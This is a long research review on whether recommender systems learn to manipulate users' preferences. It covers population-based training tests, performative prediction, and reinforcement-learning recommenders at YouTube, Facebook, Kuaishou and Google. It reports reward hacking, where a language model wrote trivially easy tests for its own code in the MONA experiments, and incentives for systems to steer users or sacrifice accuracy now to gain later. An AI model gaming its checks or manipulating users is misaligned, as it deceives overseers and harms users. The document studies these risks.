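To isolate correlation, they dropped the outer loop and trained an agent by Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans also used, but with γ = 0. The agent averages the rewards that followed each action and takes the action with the higher average, except that one time in ten it picks at random. If its current action were independent of its previous one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would settle on defecting. In practice, it usually repeats its previous action, so its average for cooperating comes mostly from steps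 after it had cooperated, where the reward is 0, and its average for defecting comes mostly from steps after it had defected, where the reward is −1/2.

In three of the five runs that the paper plots, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. An occasional defection earned 1/2 and raised the average reward for defecting, but when the agent defected repeatedly, it earned −1/2 each time and the average fell back. The average rewards for defecting and cooperating both stayed close to −0.07. Agents that passed the test ended with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

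This result depends on how the agents start. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 agents failed to learn to defect. All 10 started with a made-up memory of earning −1/2 for defecting after a defection, and in a state where the previous action was cooperation. Without this starting point, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to think Q-learning often fails this way.

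### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, another learner benefits from the favourable state it leaves behind. Since PBT ranks the learners against each other, cooperating then helps a competitor. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

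Context swapping brought the undesirable behaviour in both unit tests down to nearly the baseline level. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, no agent settled into mostly cooperating with context swapping. The method assumes that what happens in one copy of the environment doesn't affect the others, which would be hard to arrange for people who talk to each other.

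### The simulated news service

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader of type x visits with a probability that depends on that type's loyalty g_x. The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict which article the reader will click, puts an article of type ŷ at the top. The reader then clicks an article according to their type's interests, which form a row of numbers W_x. Afterwards,

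g_x ← g_x + α₁ W_{x,ŷ}

W_{x,ŷ} ← W_{x,ŷ} + α₂,

and the simulation rescales the row W_x to a length of 1. Loyalty rises or falls with the reader's interest in the top article, while interest in that type of article always goes up. The rescaling means that other interests shrink in comparison.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, both with and without PBT. Every ten steps, PBT selected learners for the accuracy of their predictions. In this experiment, it copied learners without changing their settings. With PBT, accuracy improved faster, the user base and users' interests shifted faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically consisted of a single user type after a few hundred steps.

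A more accurate recommender might shift its users' tastes faster even if it wasn't selected for doing so, because it would more often put a favourite topic at the top, which in this model strengthens the taste for it. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compare recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. PBT was associated with a larger shift than the baseline only when accuracy was above 60%, and with a smaller shift below that. They infer that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals. The comparison supports this, but it can't fully separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of accuracy, because in this simulation the shift in users can itself raise accuracy.

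Context swapping did not work here. It made learning harder without PBT and had no significant effect on the shift with PBT. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences diverge over time, so a learner moved to a new audience may need to recommend different things. In the unit tests, the right behaviour is the same in every environment.

The simulation assumes that articles change readers, so it can only test whether PBT makes the change faster or larger. The results held as long as the initial mix of readers was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. The main runs used α₁ = 0.03 and α₂ = 0.003. Krueger and colleagues suspect that interests must change slowly enough for the outer loop to exploit the shift. They call the model an extremely crude representation of reality. They didn't examine whether any platform has a comparable outer loop, though product experiments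 that keep the better-scoring version of a ranker are an obvious candidate.

### What ordinary retraining finds

Engineers usually retrain a recommender on recent data, deploy it, and repeat. Research on "performative prediction", in which a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict, clarifies when this retraining hides the incentive to change users. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces itself.

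In the supervised unit test, predicting (0, 0) is stable because it is the best response to the data it produces. But it isn't optimal, since predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ would change the data and reduce the total error from 2 to about 1.25 when σ² = 1. If a learner made that prediction, retraining on the resulting data would immediately return it to (0, 0), because each round treats the current data as fixed, without accounting for the gain from changing them.

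This supports the hope that myopic training hides the incentive. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) points out that an optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable model's, and that retraining does not, in general, reliably find the optimal model. Other researchers have developed methods that search for the optimal model directly. An engineer who adopted one of these methods to improve accuracy would reveal the incentive without changing the measure of success.

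Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where repeated retraining ends up when the model has a strong influence on the data. The paper's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, so that the prediction partly fulfils itself. Expected watch time is

αf*(x) + βh(x),

where f*(x) is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of video x, and h(x) is the current prediction. Suppose quality contributes 2 minutes and β = 0.5. If the platform begins with a prediction of 10 minutes, people watch for 2 + 5 = 7, so the next model predicts 7. The following ones predict 5.5 and 4.75, and the sequence approaches 4. It reaches the same value from any other starting point.

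If β is greater than 1, the predictions grow without bound, but Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make them converge. If β is the same for every video, the final predictions are proportional to f*, so they rank videos by quality no matter how strong the feedback is.

If β varies between videos, the system can rank a lower-quality video above a higher-quality one. A video with 2 minutes from quality and a β of 0.5 ends up with a prediction of 4 minutes, while one with 3 minutes from quality and a β of 0.1 ends up with about 3.3 and ranks lower. Prominence helps the first video more, and retraining builds this advantage into the prediction without selecting for influence.

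The result also assumes that the model doesn't change the signal. Hardt lets the signal vary over time, and retrained models follow it. If recommendations gradually changed what people wanted, later models would follow that change too, and the convergence result doesn't distinguish it from a change people made on their own.

### Short horizons and long-term scores

A short horizon doesn't prevent all undesirable influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with an example about clickbait in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, clickbait gets the most immediate engagement but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender with a horizon of one step shows it every time, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it, because disillusioned users give less reward later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube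 explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues count the myopic recommender's effect on its users as an incentive for influence, because their definition covers any best policy that changes how a person's preferences would otherwise have developed. But the recommender isn't exploiting its influence in Krueger and colleagues' sense, since it would do better if its users stayed trusting. Lengthening the horizon solves the problem of lost trust but can create a different incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of models in which preferences can change once and permanently, that influence becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon if the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it.

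Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a more favourable result for myopic training. Using the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues, they show that an agent optimized one step at a time has an instrumental control incentive over the current state and reward but not over later ones. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code, which must pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It didn't learn to do this when the rewards for each step were the same as before but each step was optimized separately.

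The proof requires that a step's score not depend on what happens afterwards. In another two-step task, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by having a fixed second model finish the task and measuring the result. The learner went back to exploiting the task across both steps. A recommender trained on one recommendation at a time has the same problem if each recommendation's score includes, say, the user's activity over the following month.

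Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is truly myopic, and the ten-item example shows how repeated retraining can reintroduce planning. Suppose a model predicts the total clicks from the current item to the end of the session, and the platform always shows the item with the higher prediction. At first, the platform shows unchanged users only familiar items, but the logs contain enough random choices to include some runs of new items. As before, three new items in a row change the user's taste, and the platform already shows changed users what they now like.

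| Retraining round | New items already seen in a row | Predicted clicks if the next item is new | Predicted clicks if it is familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 + 5.6 = 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 + 5.9 = 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 + 6.2 = 6.5 | 5.0 |

From the first retraining, the platform learns that completing a run of three leads to more clicks. The second retraining uses data from after that change, when a user who has seen one new item goes on to see the others. By the third, the platform starts plan B with a new user and gets the full 6.5 clicks. Each model predicted only the consequences of one choice under the system then in use, but the sequence of models carried out policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that finds the best long-term plan by repeatedly improving single decisions.

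Selection can also enter through the training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) finds that language models plan considerably better after fine-tuning on curated outputs from earlier versions. The process resembles reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, because the choice of which outputs to keep determines what the next model learns to produce. If users make that choice, by sharing some outputs and ignoring others, the developer may struggle to control that reward. A recommender trained to imitate only its most successful past sessions would be subject to similar selection, even if it were trained to predict only a single click in each example.

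*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises a more speculative possibility that needs no outer loop. A model trained one prediction at a time might acquire a way of reasoning that leads it to cooperate with future copies of itself. It could then make a worse prediction now to make later examples more predictable, as in the supervised unit test. The paper describes this as a potential implication of its findings about how language models learn, and doesn't show a model doing it.

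## Can preferences drift without any incentive to move them?

Preferences can drift even if nothing in a recommender's training rewards the drift. This happens whenever a system shows people what it predicts they like now, and they come to like what they see a little more. The system then correctly predicts a taste that its last recommendation helped produce, so it shows more of the same. Plan B, by contrast, needs a training process that credits the early items with the later clicks.

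How far such a loop goes depends on how exposure changes taste, which researchers in this area have mostly assumed rather than measured.

### A slight lean, amplified

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a simple rule. The user's preferences p and an item q are lists of numbers, and the user's affinity for the item is the product p · q, as in Carroll and colleagues' notation. Both lists have length 1, so affinity runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees item q_t,

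p_{t+1} ∝ p_t + η (p_t · q_t) q_t,

where η measures how impressionable the user is and ∝ stands for rescaling the result to length 1. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. The rule comes from research on opinion polarization, where it represents biased assimilation, the tendency to accept what fits one's views and react against what doesn't.

Suppose a platform has only two kinds of item, politics (1, 0) and cookery (0, 1). A user starts with an affinity of 0.72 for politics and 0.69 for cookery, and η is 0.1. A recommender that always shows the kind with the higher affinity picks politics. Each showing multiplies the ratio of the politics affinity to the cookery affinity by 1.1, so the recommender keeps picking politics.

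| Political items shown | Affinity for politics | Affinity for cookery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The recommender's estimates of the user's preferences were accurate at every step and it did not plan ahead, yet the user's nearly equal interests gave way to a single dominant one. If its initial estimate had been wrong and it had kept showing cookery, the affinity for cookery would also have reached 0.99 after 20 items, and the mistaken estimate would have looked correct in the logs.

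The rescaling makes the user's interest in cookery fall as their interest in politics rises, although they never saw a recipe. Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers had interests that competed in the same way. Real people may be able to become more interested in politics without losing interest in cookery.

### Polarization, mode collapse and stationarity

The same rule can polarize people without any personalization. Suppose a broadcaster keeps showing one item to two users, whose affinities for it start at 0.1 and −0.1. After 50 showings with η = 0.1, their affinities are about 0.996 and −0.996. Dean and Morgenstern build on earlier work that found that a population following this rule almost surely splits between two poles, even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content.

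With personalized recommendations, each user's preferences converge on whatever item the system keeps recommending to them. If 1,000 users each receive one of ten items over and over, they end up with at most ten different tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

They also prove that maximizing affinity is almost trivial in this model. If a recommender keeps repeating any one item that the user likes even slightly, its total shortfall from a perfect score stays below a fixed limit, however long it continues. A recommender can therefore score high without finding what the user originally liked best.

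Dean and Morgenstern propose a different score, p_t · p_0, which rewards keeping the user's preferences close to their starting point. Always showing the item closest to those starting preferences does badly on this score because, unless the match is exact, each showing moves the user's preferences further towards the item. A mixture of items can score higher. In the two-item example, alternating politics and cookery returns the user's preferences to 0.72 and 0.69 after every pair, but the average affinity for the items shown is about 0.69, compared with nearly 1 for a long run of politics.

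More generally, their method draws items at random, with probabilities chosen so that the pulls balance around p_0. (Formally, p_0 must be the leading eigenvector of the average of q qᵀ.) The method needs a suitable range of items around the user's taste, and its guarantee assumes that the user becomes less impressionable over time. It also needs a good estimate of p_0, but the recommendations used to estimate it already change the user.

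### When interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when a user's interest in an item becomes extreme if a system keeps showing it. In their simplest model, interest μ changes at each showing according to

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b.

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 0.1 grows to about 0.67 after 20 showings. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, it ends up at 1 wherever it started. The interest of a user who gets bored in this way doesn't become extreme, however often the item appears.

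Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that change partly at random. If there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling, it will exceed any limit in one direction or the other. If, in addition, the steps are bounded and the average step at the extremes moves interest outwards by at least a fixed amount, it goes to plus or minus infinity for good. These conditions concern the user, and the recommender only has to keep showing the item, so even random recommendations can produce extreme interests, though slowly.

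Their simulation has 100 items and shows the user five of them at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by an amount δ specific to that item, and not clicking changes it by −δ. One recommender, the "Oracle", knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five items that interest the user most. The "Optimal Oracle" ignores current interests and shows the five items with the highest δ, whose appeal grows most with each click. The Oracle represents drift because it chooses items to match current interests and not, as the Optimal Oracle does, for their effect on later ones.

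The Optimal Oracle changed interests fastest, followed by the Oracle, two bandit algorithms that had to learn the user's interests from clicks, and finally random recommendation. But Jiang and colleagues report that every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's top interests to the five most strongly reinforced items. Items that reinforce themselves quickly tend to rise to the top of a user's current interests if the user sees them often enough. A recommender that serves only current interests then picks these items, as it would if it were designed to select items that change people.

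Small random errors in the Oracle's estimates sped up the drift because they let strongly reinforcing items appear, while larger errors slowed it down. Better prediction therefore doesn't prevent drift in this model, which makes drift hard to classify as a statistical error. Continually adding new items helped by limiting how many times the user saw each one. Bandit algorithms could stop the drift this way, but the two oracles couldn't at any of the growth rates tested.

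### Preference amplification

Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so a click on one horror film gives no information about the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this omits something essential to how many recommenders work. They study matrix factorization, which represents each user and item by a short list of numbers and estimates the user's list from past responses. The score of item x for user u is s = u · x, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^{−s}).

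The user's true probability of liking it is

σ(s) + γ α r(s), with r(s) ≈ 2.33 s e^{−s²}.

Here γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and α is the distance from the prediction to 1 if the score is positive, or to 0 if it is negative. A user with γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5 for some item has a predicted probability of 62% and a true probability of 79%. If the system corrects its prediction to 79%, the true probability rises to 85%.

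The system in this model only tries to predict the latest responses. Even so, Kalimeris and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the items, that a user's preferences stay the same only if the user starts with none. Otherwise, the list u grows in magnitude with every update. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign, so likes and dislikes both grow stronger. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the predicted probabilities of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1.

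This proof depends mainly on the assumption that users' true tastes are always slightly beyond whatever the system predicts, so the prediction can never match them. The assumption also applies to every item, including those a user has never seen. It doesn't describe a person whose tastes change only through exposure and eventually stop changing.

Kalimeris and colleagues also report a test on Facebook's video recommendations. They chose users who had seen a week of recommendations in which more than 25% of the videos contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the usual ranking did not maximize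 interaction, which would be surprising if it had pushed people towards this content to increase later engagement. However, the intervention directly reduced how much of this content people saw, and the test didn't measure whether they wanted less of it.

### Movement between groups

In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) built a framework for testing how far a recommender moves people between kinds of content. They labelled half the items in a synthetic catalogue "harmful" and the other half "neutral". They sorted 2,000 simulated users by the share of harmful items in their history. "Non-radicalized" users had at most 20%, "radicalized" users at least 80%, and "semi-radicalized" users a share in between.

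The simulation follows each user for 100 choices and repeats this 50 times from the same history. In the main comparison, the user ignores the recommendations for 10% of choices and picks from the whole catalogue. For the other 90%, the user picks from the recommended list, half the time by the system's scores and half the time by their own tastes. The baseline is an "organic" version without a recommender.

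From the sequences of choices, Coppolillo and colleagues build a map of how often each user moves from one item to another. Their Algorithmic Drift Score treats this map as a random walk:

ADS = P(h|h) P(h|n) − P(n|n) P(n|h),

where P(h|n), for instance, is the probability that a walk starting at a neutral item ends at a harmful one. If 90% of walks from harmful items and 40% of walks from neutral items end at harmful ones, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. The scale runs from −1 for a user who always ends up at neutral content to 1 for one who always ends up at harmful content. A second measure subtracts the share of harmful items in the user's original history from the share after the simulation. If 2 of a user's first 20 items were harmful, and 30 of the next 100, the share rises from 10% to about 27%.

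The result depended heavily on the share of semi-radicalized users. When they made up 90% of users and each extreme made up 5%, the recommender moved users well away from their starting mix. With three groups of equal size, the results were close to the organic baseline. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which suggests to one person what people with similar histories chose. Semi-radicalized users share items with both extremes, so they link the two. Drift was also stronger when users trusted the system's scores more and ignored its recommendations less often.

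Comparing the results with the organic baseline isolates the recommender's contribution, which a before-and-after measurement would not. Coppolillo and colleagues describe the movement as drift in preferences, but the users' underlying tastes never change in their simulation. Their model shows that people's consumption can change a lot while their tastes stay the same. They also give the recommender each user's updated history without retraining it, so the simulation leaves out part of the feedback loop.

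### Learning and steering

The distinction between performatively stable and performatively optimal models helps to separate drift from the further gain available to a system that counts its own influence. *Performative Prediction* illustrates it with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In terms of recommendations, suppose a model predicts that a user will click a certain kind of item with probability 1/2 + θ. Because the prediction affects how prominently the item appears, the actual probability is

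1/2 + μ + εθ,

where μ is the user's own lean and ε is the strength of the model's influence. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, three models give the following results. The last column is the average squared difference between the prediction and the response, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence, θ = μ | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
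| Stable, θ = μ/(1 − ε) | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

Retraining the first model raises its prediction to 0.625, then to 0.631, and eventually to 0.633, where further retraining changes nothing. The user now clicks 3.3 percentage points more often than they would from their own lean alone, though no step in the process aimed at this. The optimal model raises the click rate by another 1.7 points by predicting 0.70 when the true rate is 0.65. This inaccurate prediction is optimal because responses become less random as their probability moves away from one half. This is a small example of Russell's claim that an algorithm can gain by making people more predictable.

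A later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, splits the loss of a new model θ into two parts. If D(φ) is the data that the current model φ produces and D(θ) the data that the new one would produce, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are now. The part in square brackets measures steering, or how much the model gains or loses by changing the data. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one makes the fit worse by 0.0044, but steering reduces the loss by 0.0067. Ordinary retraining compares models on existing data, so only the 0.0044 loss in fit affects the comparison, and retraining keeps the stable model. Only a search for the optimum rewards steering. *Performative Power* (2022) calls retraining ex-ante optimization and the search for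 the optimum ex-post optimization.

Researchers in this field often treat the optimum as the real goal. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) presents stability mainly as a substitute that is easier to find, though it also gives reasons to prefer stability, such as that it is easier to verify. For a recommender, the optimum may be a worse goal than stability, because it rewards changing people whenever that makes them easier to predict.

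Stability doesn't guarantee that people are unaffected, however. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, because the data from a stable model never contradict its predictions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a generalized form of stability however people respond to predictions, and offers this as an explanation for why common learning procedures don't produce runaway feedback loops. But this stability concerns the model's fit to the data it produces, and a recommender can correctly predict that a user likes politics after leaving that user with little interest in anything else.

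The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what the user saw before. But the user in the politics and cookery example responds differently after 20 items than after one. Researchers have extended the framework to cover such cases, but the simple split between learning and steering compares only two sets of data and leaves out the steps between them.

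### What would separate drift from exploitation?

Both mechanisms can produce the same change in users. In the politics and cookery example, a planner that maximized total affinity over all 20 items would also show politics every time, because politics starts with the higher affinity and each showing increases it. The user's affinity for politics would end up at 0.99 under either system, and the logs would be identical. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, even the planner wouldn't be exploiting user tampering, since it would recommend the same things if tastes were fixed.

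Accurate predictions don't settle the question either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can actively shape outcomes even when no efficient test can distinguish its predictions from what happens. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that we can't tell from a model's own data whether it is optimal, because optimality depends on the data a different model would have produced. Field experiments measure how far feeds move people, but they can't separate the two mechanisms.

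A more informative test would use two items that new users are equally likely to click, only one of which makes them more engaged later. A system that serves users' present taste has no incentive to favour that item, but a system that exploits changes in taste does. The test needs users who haven't yet seen either item, because once the reinforcing item has changed someone's taste, a myopic recommender will favour it too, as Jiang and colleagues' Oracle did. Clickbait like that in Carroll and colleagues' example allows a test in the other direction, because it reduces later engagement.

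Engineers with access to the training process could also make the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition by retraining the recommender with its influence on later tastes removed. They would have to keep its other long-term effects, or a recommender that only plans around which users will leave would appear to exploit its power to change them. These effects are easy to separate in a simulator, but in data from real people, a change in taste and a user's departure can both appear only as missing clicks.

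## Are recommenders in use optimized for long-term effects on users?

Some recommenders in use are trained for long-term engagement, with rewards that cover periods ranging from a few hours to many visits. The engagement gains that companies have published are small. None of the main papers reports whether the gains come from changing what people want. In the clearest documented case of a firm acting on a lasting change in its users, Google reduced the number of search ads it showed.

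### Four systems in use

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel et al., 2018) describes a system that picks candidate videos for YouTube, which a separate model then ranks. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) reports a test of the SlateQ method in the ranking model for YouTube's home page. Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018, *Horizon*). The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou trains part of its ranking to bring users back sooner (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*).

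| System | Reward | Horizon | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidates (Chen and colleagues) | A mix of user activities; zero without a click | 4–10 hours | Watch time up 0.85% after one change to the training |
| YouTube home page (Ie and colleagues) | Engagement | Up to N days, with N undisclosed | More engagement per session than the myopic system over three weeks |
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Activity and interactions, minus a penalty for each notification | Undisclosed; several weeks of data for people who run pages | "Significant improvement" over the previous system, without a figure |
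| Kuaishou (Cai and colleagues) | Short gaps between visits, plus watch time and interactions | Many visits, each counting 5% less than the one before | App opens up 0.450%, daily users up 0.2% |

The 0.85% gain in the first row came from adjusting the training to account for YouTube showing several videos at once. It doesn't measure the benefit of planning ahead, because in every test that Chen and colleagues ran, both groups of users had a system with the same reward and the same horizon. It also can't be added to the gains from their other tests because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each improved version became the control for the next.

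The SlateQ test does compare horizons. Ie and colleagues kept the production system's network design and inputs, but had it predict both immediate engagement and engagement on the user's later visits, instead of immediate engagement alone. They discounted later visits, so that one t days later counted γ^(t/c) times as much as one now, where c sets the time scale. Engagement rose, but the test doesn't show why. A long-horizon system might do better because it avoids disappointing videos, because it recommends a channel with a large back catalogue, or because it changes what people enjoy.

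### Could these systems learn to change tastes?

YouTube's candidate system has the two things that user tampering requires, a reward that extends beyond the next click and a state that can reflect a change in taste. The state is a list of numbers representing the user, which a neural network updates after each video the user responds to. Chen and colleagues intend it to capture "evolving user interests". If one video makes someone keener on similar ones later that evening, the training can credit the first video with the extra watching. If the taste takes weeks to form, the extra watching comes too late to be counted in the reward.

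But other details of the training make it harder to learn a plan like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where even items that users didn't click could polarize them. Chen and colleagues train their policy only on recommendations that earned some reward, and leave the others out of the user's state, because they assume that people hardly notice videos they don't click. An ignored video therefore gets no credit for a later click that it helped cause. SlateQ likewise updates its estimate of a video's long-term value only when the user clicks on it.

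The system also learns from logs that older recommenders produced. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues multiply the weight of each logged recommendation by

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

the probability that the new policy would choose video a for a user in state s, divided by the probability that the older systems would. They ignore the same ratio for the later recommendations, because multiplying many ratios makes the estimates erratic. So a video gets credit for whatever followed when the older systems chose the rest of the session. Finding a sequence like plan B would then take several rounds of retraining, as in the ten-item example, and YouTube retrained this model continuously on data less than a day old.

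*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) removes part of this restriction. It also trains on logged sessions, but multiplies the ratios over several steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of three successive items, the correction for that sequence is 8, whereas correcting only for the first step would give 2. As a result, a rare sequence with a high reward has more influence on a single round of training.

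Correcting for the fact that earlier models produced the training logs can also weaken a feedback loop. Without the correction, YouTube's model favoured videos partly because earlier models had shown them often. The correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently chosen videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, but watch time didn't change significantly.

Kuaishou's system has a longer horizon but less control over what people see. For each request, it chooses eight weights between 0 and 4 for the formula that combines predicted responses, such as watch time, likes and comments, into a score for each video. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. The system could learn that some users return sooner if it gives more weight to comments, but because it only sets the weights, it can steer them towards a subject only indirectly. The state includes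 the user's age, gender and location, general statistics about past behaviour, and the videos and responses from the last three requests. A change in taste would affect the state if it changed what the user had recently watched or liked.

Cai and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95 per visit and applied no discount within a visit. A gap between visits therefore counts about half as much if it comes 14 visits later, which could be two weeks for one person and two days for another. In a simulator built from Kuaishou logs, the average gap was 2.001 days with a basic version that had a discount factor of 0 and so considered only the gap before the next visit. Raising the factor to 0.9 reduced the average to 1.961 days, and adding the rest of their method, which handles noisy and delayed rewards, reduced it to 1.892. Looking beyond the next visit accounted for less of the improvement than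 these additions did.

Facebook's notification system replaced models that predicted whether people would click. It uses Q-learning to compare the long-term value of sending a notification with that of dropping it. Such a system might detect changes in users' habits, since people can learn to open the app when their phone buzzes or to ignore the buzzing.

The engineers also built a tool that checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. The tool learns a model of the environment from logged data and looks for a feature of the state that both depends on the system's actions and predicts the reward. Plan B depends on the same two links. If the tool finds no such feature, the engineers can use a simpler method. The tool can find one even when preferences don't change, for example the number of notifications someone has received that day. But its output would show which features of users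 a system can change to increase its reward.

### How Google measured a lasting change in users

In Facebook's test, the new notification system performed as well as the old one at first, then better as it retrained each day on its own data. Gauci and colleagues attribute the improvement to better data. But the results would look much the same if users were slowly forming a habit, and an ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares outcomes, can't distinguish between these explanations.

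In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) solved a similar problem for Google's search ads. They wanted to know how the ads people see affect their willingness to click on ads later. They call a fall in this willingness "blindness" and a rise "sightedness". Suppose one group sees ads chosen by the usual method and another sees ads chosen by a new method. After three months, the groups may click at different rates both because they are seeing different ads that day and because the ads they saw earlier changed their willingness to click.

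Their first solution was a "post-period". When the treatment ends, both groups see ads chosen in the same way, so any remaining difference in clicking comes from what they saw before. This works only after the experiment is over, so the researchers added a second group that also gets B but consists of different users each day, drawn from a large pool that otherwise gets A. Each day, the permanent group and the daily group see ads chosen in the same way, but only the permanent group has a long history with B.

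Suppose that on day 60 the permanent group clicks on 5.3% of ads, the daily group on 5.0%, and a group that still gets A on 4.0%. The one-percentage-point difference between the last two groups is the immediate effect of B. The 0.3-point difference between the permanent and daily groups is the effect of what users have learned from 60 days of B, a 6% rise in their willingness to click.

Google identified users by their browser cookies, and the researchers call the method the "cookie cookie-day" comparison. They applied it to ten changes in the number of ads and in how Google ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same speed. They then built models that used the quality of the ads to predict the change in users' willingness to click. They had little data, because each data point came from a study that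 usually took about three months.

### From measurement to objective

Google put the learned change into its objective. In 2011 it altered the function that decides which search ads appear, and in what order, to include the long-term effect of showing each ad. Google (2023) gives a version of the formula in internal slides that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company:

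long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − β,

where β is the "blindness" cost. Suppose one advertiser offers $2.00 per click for an ad with a 5% click rate, and another offers $1.00 for an ad with an 8% rate. The first ad is worth 10 cents per showing and the second 8 cents. If the first is misleading and its blindness cost is 3 cents, its value falls to 7 cents and the second ad wins.

The slides say, "We set reserves to maximize long term revenue". (Reserves are the minimum values an ad must reach to appear.) The slides also describe a project called Melting Pot, which raised the reserves and sharply reduced the number of ads. Revenue fell heavily at first, but revenue per thousand recovered after several weeks and total revenue after several months. Hohnhold and colleagues report that Google cut the number of ads on smartphones by about half over two years because the long-term studies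 had shown strong effects on users.

This case comes close to meeting Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. If ads didn't change people's later clicking, β in the formula would be zero, and the auction would sometimes pick different ads. But Google's engineers measured the effect and wrote it into the objective themselves, so the case doesn't show a learning algorithm discovering it. The ads may also have changed what users knew more than what they liked, since someone who keeps finding useless pages behind ads learns that ads aren't worth clicking.

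LinkedIn has studied the same trade-off. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana et al., 2019) reports experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time when their feeds contain more or fewer ads. Later research at Google models the effect for each user separately, whereas Hohnhold and colleagues measured only averages over large groups. According to PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift*, the model represents a user's state as a personal click rate that changes with the ads shown in each round. Reinforcement learning then balances current revenue against future revenue, taking into account how the ads influence the user.

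### Recommenders designed to shift taste

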